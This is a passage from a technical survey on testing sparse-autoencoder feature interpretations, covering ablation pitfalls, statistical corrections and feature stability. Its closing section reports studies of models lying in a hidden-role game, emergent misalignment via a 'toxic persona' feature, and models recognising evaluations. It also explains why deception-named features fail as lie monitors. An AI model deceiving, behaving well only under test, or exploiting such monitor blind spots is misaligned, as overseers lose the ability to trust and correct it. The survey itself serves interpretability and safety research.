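Here "own" is the part independent of the core, and γ is the strength of the coupling. For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so these *counterweights* opposed the answer more strongly when the core signal was stronger. Ablating the core removes this added opposition, which can look like a repair. A backup that switched on at a threshold would produce a bend instead of a line. The lines predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

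The evidence is good for this task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be much lower elsewhere. The linear relation also broke down beyond a dose of −1, and none of the directions came from a sparse autoencoder.

If other parts of the model counteract autoencoder features too, a small ablation effect may be the difference between two large, opposing effects. It would still correctly measure the feature's net influence, but it would not be evidence that later layers ignore the feature.

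Redundancy among features is easier to test, by ablating several together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found that removing selected groups lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The features in the steering-grid study that did more damage when subtracted together may be another example, although edit size explains part of that result. A group test can find only redundancy within the chosen group, so the group may still seem unimportant if its backup is an attention head or an unselected feature.

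The best way to conclude that later layers don't use a feature is therefore to rule out other explanations. This conclusion becomes plausible when the feature fires, edits across its natural range have no effect at any relevant token, and ablating it together with similar features has no additional effect. Even then, it applies only to the prompts and outputs tested.

### A strong effect that the name does not describe

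The simplest explanation is that the name was based on the tokens that activate the feature rather than on the feature's effects. The "hair" feature, for example, promotes a word that is not among its activating tokens. If so, a new name based on the feature's effects should pass a test on fresh steered text.

Absorption can also produce this symptom. The name "short" correctly describes where the absorbing feature fires, but ablating the feature also damages the model's knowledge of the first letter, which looks like an unexplained side effect. To test whether absorption is the cause, researchers can remove the feature's "starts with S" component and repeat the ablation. If the damage disappears, the feature carries a broader concept that its name omits.

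In other cases the edit itself creates the effect by producing activations that do not occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods, including autoencoder reconstruction. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

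Combining values that each occur naturally can still produce an activation that the model never produces. Suppose a model's activations all lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle at a distance of √2 r from the origin.

Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore its direction, but misleading if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that answers A when the sum of three units is above zero. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none of the three. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to a B input changes the answer to A, as intended. For one of the two kinds of B input, however, the whole sum comes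 from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

Grant and colleagues suggest recording which units an edit turns on that natural inputs do not, or moving the edited activation back into the natural range and checking whether the effect survives. In their example, moving the activation back makes the answer A disappear. But the move puts it at the midpoint between the two kinds of natural A activation, which the network does not classify as A anyway. Losing the effect therefore suggests that the edit worked by an unnatural route but does not prove it. They also recommend testing an edit in new contexts, because one that seems harmless in some can change the answer in others.

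### Dormant pathways

Patching can activate an unused route even when the edit is small. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1 gives

h′ = h_B + [v · (h_A − h_B)] v

For the patch to change the answer, activations must differ along v between the two prompts, and moving along v must affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of v:

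v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected part differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The dormant part can change the output but has the same value on both prompts. If the prompts differ by Δ along the disconnected part, the patch adds

(Δ/2)(v_disconnected + v_dormant)

Later layers respond only to the second term, which carries a signal that was not there in either original run.

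A network with three hidden units makes this concrete. For an input x, the hidden activation and output are

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies x to the output through the third unit. The first unit tracks x but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the third unit still holds 1.

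Patching either the first or the second unit alone leaves the output at 1. The output changes only when the patch combines them. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an encoder that reads the first two units would track the input correctly, and that patching along the same direction would change the output as expected. The feature would pass both kinds of test without being part of the route that the network normally uses.

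Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". They searched for directions that encode the order of the names, then patched those directions between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the correct name.

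| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it outside the same ignored directions | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction depends heavily on a component that cannot affect later layers. Patching it also has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, which slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect. MLP neurons are more prone to this problem because the layer compresses 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on its output.

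Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that these results are illusions. They argue that real representations naturally extend into directions that later layers ignore. In the three-unit network, they calculate that even the third unit, which determines the output, loses 80 percent of its effect when the patch keeps only the part that later layers read. They also regard changing only 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues defend the change in preference as the better measure, because several components in GPT-2 share the signal and patching one may not be enough to change the answer.

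The 80 percent loss depends on leaving the readable part at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as in a standard patch, preserves the full effect of both the third unit and the misleading direction. Because the network has only one output, both directions leave the same readable part. This toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. The comparison in GPT-2 is more informative, especially the contrast with patching the whole layer, but it covers directions found by optimisation, not autoencoder features.

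### Features that can steer but not monitor

Bal used a toy model with known concepts to test how often a feature with the right direction fails to fire. The model compressed 32 concepts into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two autoencoders with 128 features each on the model's activations. One allowed four active features per input and recovered the concepts well, while the other allowed 13 and served as a degraded example. He matched each of the 22 concepts to the feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring its sign, and presented each concept alone 500 times.

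In the degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features were *inert*, meaning that they never fired for their concept. In the well-trained one, 2 of 22 were inert. Bal's abstract says the 17 had passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but the detailed results identify only one of them above it, so most were probably poor matches. In a later run with fixed computing settings, Bal counted only matches above the threshold and found 3 inert features out of 18 in the degraded autoencoder and 2 out of 22 in the well-trained one. This run is better evidence that a close geometric match can fail, and the gap between the two autoencoders looks much smaller in it.

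The two failures in the well-trained autoencoder were nearly perfect matches, with similarities above 0.999. The toy model had stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for each line. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so each of these features fired for only one concept in its pair.

The feature could still steer towards the silent concept. Across the five such pairs in the two autoencoders, subtracting the decoder direction raised that concept's output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average, while ablation had exactly zero effect on the concept. A monitor built on such a feature would miss the concept every time, but steering with the correct sign would work very well. Better training does not remove the problem, because a single feature for the shared line is an efficient way to represent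 both concepts.

Bal repeated the check on one layer of GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Even with the similarity threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was inert. That is 14 percent of matches, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 58 percent, so the problem could be very rare or affect more than half of matches. The inert feature might also fire elsewhere, since Bal examined only the final token of eight prompts. The check shows little more than that an inert match can occur in a real dictionary, and it does not identify the cause.

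### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Possible cause | Next test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good name, no effect | Feature silent on the edited text | Measure the fired fraction | It is at or near zero |
| | Absorption | Ablate the features that fire where the named one is silent | A more specific feature carries the effect |
| | Wrong token or layer | Edit other tokens and earlier layers | An effect appears |
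| | Edit too small or poorly centred | Try several doses within the natural range | The effect changes steadily with dose |
| | Redundancy or compensation | Ablate related features together, with matched groups as controls | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects |
| | Later layers ignore the feature | Complete the tests above | None finds an effect |
| Effect, poor name | Feature acts mainly on the output | Write a name from its effects and test it on fresh text | The new name passes |
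| | Feature has absorbed a broader concept | Remove that concept's direction and repeat the ablation | The unexplained effect disappears |
| | Edit outside the natural range | Use smaller edits and check for newly active units | The effect needs unnatural activations |
| | Dormant pathway | Patch the ignored and readable parts separately | Neither part has much effect alone |
| Steers a concept but never fires on it | Opposite concepts share one feature | Check the sign of the match and steer both ways | Each sign promotes a different concept |

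## Testing many features at once

An audit of a whole dictionary runs the tests described so far on hundreds or thousands of features, so some features pass by luck. The best scores also tend to be the most inflated by luck, so they usually fall on a retest.

### Separate data for finding, naming and testing

Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of ablating each of 1,000 features and keeps the ten with the largest estimates. Even if no feature has any effect, noise alone makes those ten estimates average about 2.6 standard errors, well above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the researcher estimated the same ten effects again on fresh prompts, they would average about zero.

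Real effects shrink as well. If the true effects θ are spread around zero with variance τ², and each estimate x adds noise with variance σ², then for normal distributions

E[θ | x] = x · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the noise is as large as the spread of true effects, a feature selected for its large estimated effect will on average have half that effect on new prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to the same mistake in brain research, where analyses that were not independent of each other greatly overstated correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

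An audit of many features therefore needs a third part of the data for finding candidates, in addition to the separate texts for naming and scoring discussed earlier. Any choice that depends on results, such as which layer to use or how strongly to steer, should be made without the data reserved for the final tests. Guo and colleagues chose their features using 7,063 prompts and measured every gradient and edit on 1,755 others.

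*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used one part of its data to match each feature to the next token that its firing best predicted, and reserved another part for testing. For 118 of the 600 selected features, this token was "send", as in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the matching data, always in the same article, and never in the test data. Without the split, those features could have been tested on the same article that suggested their interpretation.

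### How many of the findings are false

Splitting the data makes each test fair, but it does not stop lucky passes from accumulating. Suppose 100 of 1,000 features have real effects. A test with 80 percent power detects 80 of them. At a 5 percent threshold, it also passes 45 of the 900 features without effects. The researcher reports 125 findings, of which 45, or 36 percent, are false. In general, for a share π of real effects, a threshold α and power w,

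false share = α(1 − π) / [ α(1 − π) + wπ ]

If only ten of the 1,000 features had real effects, about 86 percent of the findings would be false.

Researchers can control either of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of making even one false finding. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5 percent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.00005. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false findings:

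FDR = E[ F / R ]

where R is the number of findings, F is the number of false ones, and the ratio counts as zero when there are no findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

It then accepts the first k features, with q as the target rate. The table applies these rules to the example, assuming two-sided tests and real effects of equal size.

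| Rule | Expected true findings | Expected false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent threshold, no correction | 80 | 45 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10 percent | about 51 | about 5 |
| Bonferroni, 5 percent | about 10 | 0.05 |

The right correction for multiple testing depends on how the findings will be used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested all 24,576 features of a GPT-2 autoencoder for differences between prompts the model got right and wrong. It used Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction, because a person would then interpret each significant feature. A few false findings do less harm when the findings are only candidates for further testing. Guo and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg to select features within each task, and Cho and colleagues used it to test whether ablating single-token features lowered the matching logits.

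The guarantee holds on average over repeated studies, so a particular list with a 10 percent target may contain a larger or smaller share of false findings. The standard procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. This assumption may fail because features in the same dictionary often fire together and have overlapping directions. A version that allows any dependence divides the target q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, this sum is about 7.5. The count of tests should include every attempt. If a researcher tries five steering strengths on each of 1,000 features and reports the best result for each, the count is 5,000.

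Correcting for multiple tests removes only errors due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* correlates the activations of a randomly weighted language model with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some correlations pass an uncorrected 5 percent threshold, but according to the paper they would probably not survive correction. Other effects are harder to dismiss because they are clearly larger than chance, yet a random network produces effects just as large. Similarly, with a large enough sample, even a trivial change in the output from editing a feature is statistically significant. The matched controls described earlier are therefore a better comparison than zero.

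### Stopping an ablation test early

Ordinary p-values are not valid if researchers check results as they arrive and stop once a feature looks significant, which they may do to save compute when ablating thousands of features on many prompts. Testing at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches raises the chance of a false finding to about 19 percent.

An *e-value* avoids the problem. It is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the feature has no effect. A simple version works like a series of bets. For each prompt, the researcher ablates both the feature and a matched control. The feature wins if its ablation damages the answer more. If the feature is no different from the control, wins and losses are equally likely. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each prompt:

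Eₙ = (1 + λx₁)(1 + λx₂) … (1 + λxₙ)

where x is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and λ is the share of the stake bet each time. Without a real effect, the expected stake remains 1. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The researcher can therefore stop at any point without inflating the error rate.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, presented at an ICML workshop in July 2026, builds a running e-value for each feature from paired ablations. To control the false discovery rate across features, Khera uses the e-BH procedure from *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020). It sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the first k, for the largest k that satisfies

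e₍ₖ₎ ≥ m / (kα)

This works under any dependence between features, which suits overlapping dictionary features better than the standard procedure does.

On GPT-2 small, Khera tested 89 candidate features on the task with sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. Six passed at a 5 percent false discovery rate. For six to pass, each must have an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. In the betting example, a feature that won 90 percent of its comparisons would typically reach that value in about 20 prompts with λ = 0.5, while one that won 60 percent would need about 280, even with the best λ. The method therefore favours features with large effects. In Khera's synthetic test, where the true effects were known, it recovered features in proportion to their effect size and made no false discoveries in ten runs.

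Five of the six GPT-2 features have published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger with a count of how many of the other 83 also have fitting interpretations. The test controls false claims that a feature is *necessary* for the task, provided the researcher did not use the test prompts to choose the candidates. It does not test whether the feature's name describes its effect, and a feature the model uses could still fail the test if the model has a good backup for it.

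*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the size of an effect that remain valid no matter when testing stops. The method works for scores with a fixed range, and researchers can direct later tests towards suspected failures if they reweight the results. They must state which inputs and interventions the average covers, since a different choice can change the result.

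### Knockoffs

The knockoff method controls the false discovery rate without editing the model, by giving each feature an artificial competitor. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to film-review sentiment in Pythia-70M:

1. Record feature activations on 4,096 labelled sentences, and keep the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768.
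2. Generate a knockoff for each feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but they are created without looking at the labels.
3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all the features and knockoffs.
4. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the feature's own weight: Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.
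5. Accept features with W of at least τ, the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to rank below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. With q at 10 percent, Enkhbayar accepted 129 features, so at most 11 others had equally large negative scores.

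The 10 percent limit on false discoveries applies to the average over repeated studies, so it does not support Enkhbayar's claim that at most 10 percent of these 129 features are false. A feature can also carry relevant signal without beating its knockoff, especially if another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75 percent of the 512 carry none does not follow. The features with the most negative scores need not be "misleading" either, because some irrelevant features are expected to get negative scores under this method.

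The guarantee depends on knowing how the feature activations are distributed. Enkhbayar assumed a normal distribution, which fits poorly because activations are never negative and, for most features, are usually zero. Keeping only the most active features reduces the problem but excludes rare features from the audit.

Khera's comparison also used knockoffs with a normal distribution, and they recovered none of the 89 candidates. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict a label once the other features are known, which is a different claim from the one ablation tests. As the previous two sections explained, a feature can pass either test and fail the other, so this result does not show that ablation is more sensitive.

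### Null controls and matched features

Another way to check a test is to run it on candidates that should fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) did this for a common method of interpreting features, then checked the accepted features by ablation.

The study trained autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It used 60 percent of the text for training, 20 percent for interpreting features and 20 percent for ablation. Instead of writing names, it assigned each feature the next token that became most common where the feature fired, relative to that token's usual frequency:

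enrichment = P(token | feature fires) / P(token)

A feature passed if this ratio was above 4. In each of the four layers, the study tested four null candidates: a random direction, a scrambled decoder direction, a real decoder direction with added noise, and a feature that rarely fired. All 16 failed, with ratios of at most 1.2, so by this measure the test appeared to work very well.

The study then ablated each of the 150 most enriched features in each layer. If C is the assigned token, the ablation should damage the prediction of C more than other predictions:

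S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error

ΔL is the increase in prediction loss. A feature counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss on C increased. Each feature had three control features from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different assigned tokens. The study also ablated the controls and measured how much this worsened prediction of the original feature's token. It left out 191 features whose token was too rare in the test data and four without a suitable control.

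| Model and layer | Features tested | Supported | Controls supported | Known directions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

The difference of 45 percentage points has a 95 percent interval from 29 to 58. This is strong evidence that enrichment gives information about a feature's effect beyond how often and how strongly the feature fires. The control figure makes the result look slightly better than it should because it depends on a majority of the three controls. Using only the first control gives 2 percent, about what chance allows at this threshold. The study did not correct for testing 405 features, but it found support for 183 of them, and chance alone would produce only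 about ten.

Even so, more than half of the features that passed the enrichment test failed the ablation test. The null candidates could not reveal this problem, because they show only whether a test accepts candidates with nothing in them, not whether the accepted features have the effects that people infer from them. These candidates were also easy to reject. The noisy copies had ratios of 1.0 to 1.2, while the original features had ratios of 137 to 187. Even if the 16 null candidates had been a random sample of possible nulls, the test could still accept up to 17 percent of such candidates.

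The ablation test itself may have caused some of these failures. As a positive control, the study ablated directions chosen using gradients to affect the assigned token, and the last column of the table shows how often the test detected them. In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, removing these directions usually damaged other predictions more than the intended one, so the control could not be used to measure the test's sensitivity there. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65 percent of the 405, and 30 percent failed both tests. The study ran no matched controls for activation, so this result is harder to interpret than the 45 percent for ablation.

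The researchers fixed their main comparison in advance, but after a first result of 46 percent against 7 percent they changed several details, including the data split, the definition of the assigned token and the form of ablation. The two results agree on the main point, though a new study using the final procedure would be more convincing than either.

### Whether a feature recurs

All these tests use a fixed dictionary. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start produces another dictionary, and a feature that passed every test may have no counterpart in it.

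*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, from June 2026, measures how often this happens. It trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order and changed only the starting weights. A feature reappears in another run if some decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. For each feature i in one run, the study estimated

p̂ᵢ = (runs in which the feature reappears) / 95

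The average was about 0.75. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent of them. Longer training reduced the share of features in the second group, but that share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and affected the model's predictions less. Their names referred to substrings in 39 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for stable features. But together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. If several concepts share a small region, an autoencoder can divide it into directions in many equally good ways, so each run finds the same region but different features.

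Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report repeatability whenever they design, compare or share autoencoders. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries A and B one to one, in the way that gives the highest average similarity:

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

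Here n is the number of pairs, and this MCC is unrelated to the Matthews coefficient used for naming tests. Song and colleagues reached an MCC of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, although earlier work had found overlaps as low as 30 percent between runs. An average does not show which features recur, so auditing particular features also requires a figure for each, such as p̂.

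No design is the most repeatable in every setting. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, TopK recovered the true features much better than the simplest design (0.97 against 0.63). TopK was also more consistent on a vision model in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) (0.88 against 0.75). In the June study on GPT-2, the simplest design had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

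The evidence for recurrence became stronger in October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sums of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary with m features recovers every atomic feature whose frequency p satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atomic features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves less in this tail, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

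The test used two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data. In both comparisons, more common features were more likely to recur.

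These results fit the June findings better than they may seem to. Both studies found that frequent features tend to recur and rare ones often don't. The 70 percent is also a small core of about 2,900 features, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary. We don't yet know whether the pattern holds across sizes and datasets for models that generate text. An auditor interested in a rare behaviour should check the specific feature, because a high average for the dictionary may reflect mostly common features.

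A match is also a fairly loose criterion. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so steering with one could have noticeably different effects from steering with the other. Even a feature that matches almost perfectly may not fire on the expected concept, as Bal found in the toy model described earlier. Training can also reliably reach a poor solution. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Alexis D. (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features, and the typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true direction.

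Recurrence across training runs does not validate a feature's name, because measuring it compares directions or activations and does not use the name. The "apostrophes" feature could reappear in every run, and its name would still omit that the feature promotes "s". Song and colleagues found that more consistent dictionaries receive more similar names across runs, but an explainer that overlooks something in one run will probably overlook it in the next. A more useful check is to give the original name to the matching feature in a second dictionary and repeat the naming and effect tests there. If the name passes, it is less likely to depend on one training run. If the feature has no match, its name may still be accurate for the original dictionary, and a monitor that uses that dictionary can still rely on it.

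## Named features in safety investigations

Safety researchers use feature names as evidence about a model's conduct, for example that it was lying or had recognised a test. These names come from the usual procedure but are harder to check than one like "Arabic script". Lies have no distinctive vocabulary, and a feature that fires on text about lying may not fire when the model lies.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

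Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early quantitative test of steering by name. Esin Durmus and colleagues chose 29 features from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, all with names related to social bias or political views. They steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model's general knowledge at each. For all 29 features, accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, so they looked for effects on bias only within it.

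Some effects matched the features' names. As the strength rose from −5 to 5, the feature named "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, although it did not seem to activate on text about immigration. A feature named for immigration changed those answers by only 3.9 percent.

The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. A reader might have expected from the name that the feature would reduce bias. Durmus and colleagues point out that automatic names describe the topic of the text that activates a feature, not the direction of the feature's effect.

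A change in the expected direction can also have a cause unrelated to the feature's name. Strengthening a "political neutrality" feature moved anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, which the researchers interpreted as neutrality. If each question has two options, a model that answers at random would also reach 50 percent. The evidence is better for the feature named "multiple perspectives and balance". At a strength of 5, it lowered the age bias score by 17 percent without changing accuracy on the bias test, which random answering would have reduced.

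The study covered 319 combinations of 29 features and 11 kinds of bias, so a few surprising side effects could be due to chance. It is good evidence that these features influence answers on charged topics, and that their names are an unreliable guide to which answers will change. But the side effects may not be specific to feature steering, since changing the prompt affected unrelated topics about as much in a preliminary comparison.

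### Deception features during lies

In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues tested features that automatic naming had linked to deception. They gave models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. They instructed the models to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

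The researchers then looked at features from a public dictionary for Gemma 2. Features named "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the lies. Only a feature named for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

These names may still be accurate for ordinary text. An explainer would write "deception and betrayal" for a feature that fires on reports of fraud, and a model's statement "I am a Liberal" contains nothing of the kind. The features' failure to fire is therefore evidence against using them to detect the model's own lies, but naming tests check a different claim. Part of the evidence is weaker still, because it comes from Gemma reading transcripts in which GPT-4 had concealed insider trading.

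The secrecy feature's firing when the model lies needs to be compared with its firing when the model plays honestly. The rules of the game mention hidden roles often, so the feature might fire just as often when the model belongs to the other faction and tells the truth. Without that comparison, reliable firing during lies is not evidence that the feature detects lying.

For the steering test, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a commercial tool for Llama 3.3 70B that sets a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). They tried more than 100 features with names related to deception, identity, scheming or concealment, and the model kept lying about its role. Suppressing a feature named for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool had some effect, but this was an easier task. The equivalent test for deception would check whether suppression stops the model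 from writing *about* deception, whereas the experiment required the model to change its answer about itself.

There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but severely damaged the text.
- Maximising a feature named "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

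The third is the most interesting because its effect is close to what its name suggests, but it is the best of more than 100 attempts, so it needs a retest on new prompts. Small samples can also hide partial successes. If a model lies in all of ten trials with a feature suppressed, its true rate of honest answers could still be as high as 26 percent.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with overall activation patterns, which separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals on 149 prompts about insider trading. However, the features that differed most had names such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". These features may reflect the form of a response that places an order rather than lying about the order.

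The study supports the narrow conclusion that searching a list of feature names for "deception" is a poor way to find a feature that detects or prevents lies. The dictionaries may still contain such a feature under another name.

### The "toxic persona" feature

OpenAI researchers selected features by their effects and named them last. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what happens when developers fine-tune a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. The model may then give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. To find features involved in it, they took the following steps:

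1. Record the activations of 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength.
3. For the most effective features, adjust the strength so that at most 10 percent of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
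4. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction and check whether misalignment falls.
5. Name the ten features from their activating texts and the tokens they promote.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports that a feature named "toxic persona" had the strongest influence on misalignment. Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is much better evidence that the feature affects behavior than its name alone, because adding and subtracting it had opposite effects and the result held across several fine-tuned models.

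The study used the same 44 prompts to find the features, choose between them and measure their effects, so the measured effect is probably somewhat overstated. It also did not include an ablation, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models need this feature to misbehave.

The steering test does not show that the feature represents a "persona". The grader looked for malicious intent and for illegal or unethical advice, so a feature for hostile language in general might also have passed. Some of the evidence for a persona comes from a different model, the reasoning model o3-mini. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad advice, its written reasoning mentioned alternative characters, such as a "bad boy" persona, on many more prompts than when they rewarded it for good advice. This makes the persona interpretation plausible for GPT-4o, but a direct test would check whether steering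 GPT-4o makes it adopt a character.

The feature may also be useful for monitoring. Among the models studied, its average increase over the test prompts separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes rose before a problem appeared in the sampled answers. Because that result concerns whole models, a monitor for single answers would need evidence that the feature distinguishes a harmful answer from a harmless one by the same model.

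### Safety features in reward models

Named features can also help to select training data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models, which score answers during the training of a language model. The data consisted of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each feature i, they compared the total activation h⁺ on preferred answers with the total h⁻ on rejected ones:

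sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that limits the scores of rarely active features. GPT-4o then interpreted the features with the largest scores of either sign and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On a separate random sample of 500 features, its ratings were identical to human ratings for more than 80 percent. Both had only the activating text to go on, so their agreement does not extend to the features' effects.

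Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the top rating and used them to score the training pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs and retraining improved the reward model's safety score. This is evidence that the 32 features are useful as a group for sorting data, but it does not test whether any individual feature's name is accurate.

GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its published score is +0.59, which means it is more active in preferred answers. It may fire on refusals that mention the harmful request. A researcher could use the feature with the wrong sign if its name does not distinguish mentioning harm from promoting it.

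### Evaluation awareness in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Recent cards from Anthropic use internal evidence to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test overstates its safety in ordinary use. The model may not mention its suspicion, so researchers also look for it in the activations.

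The most direct experiment is to suppress the relevant features and observe whether behaviour gets worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that features related to evaluations, including one named "AI safety", fired more often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training progressed, and that Anthropic researchers then steered the model along such features. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* treats honeypot scenarios, which offer the model a staged opportunity to misbehave, separately from audits that run over many turns.

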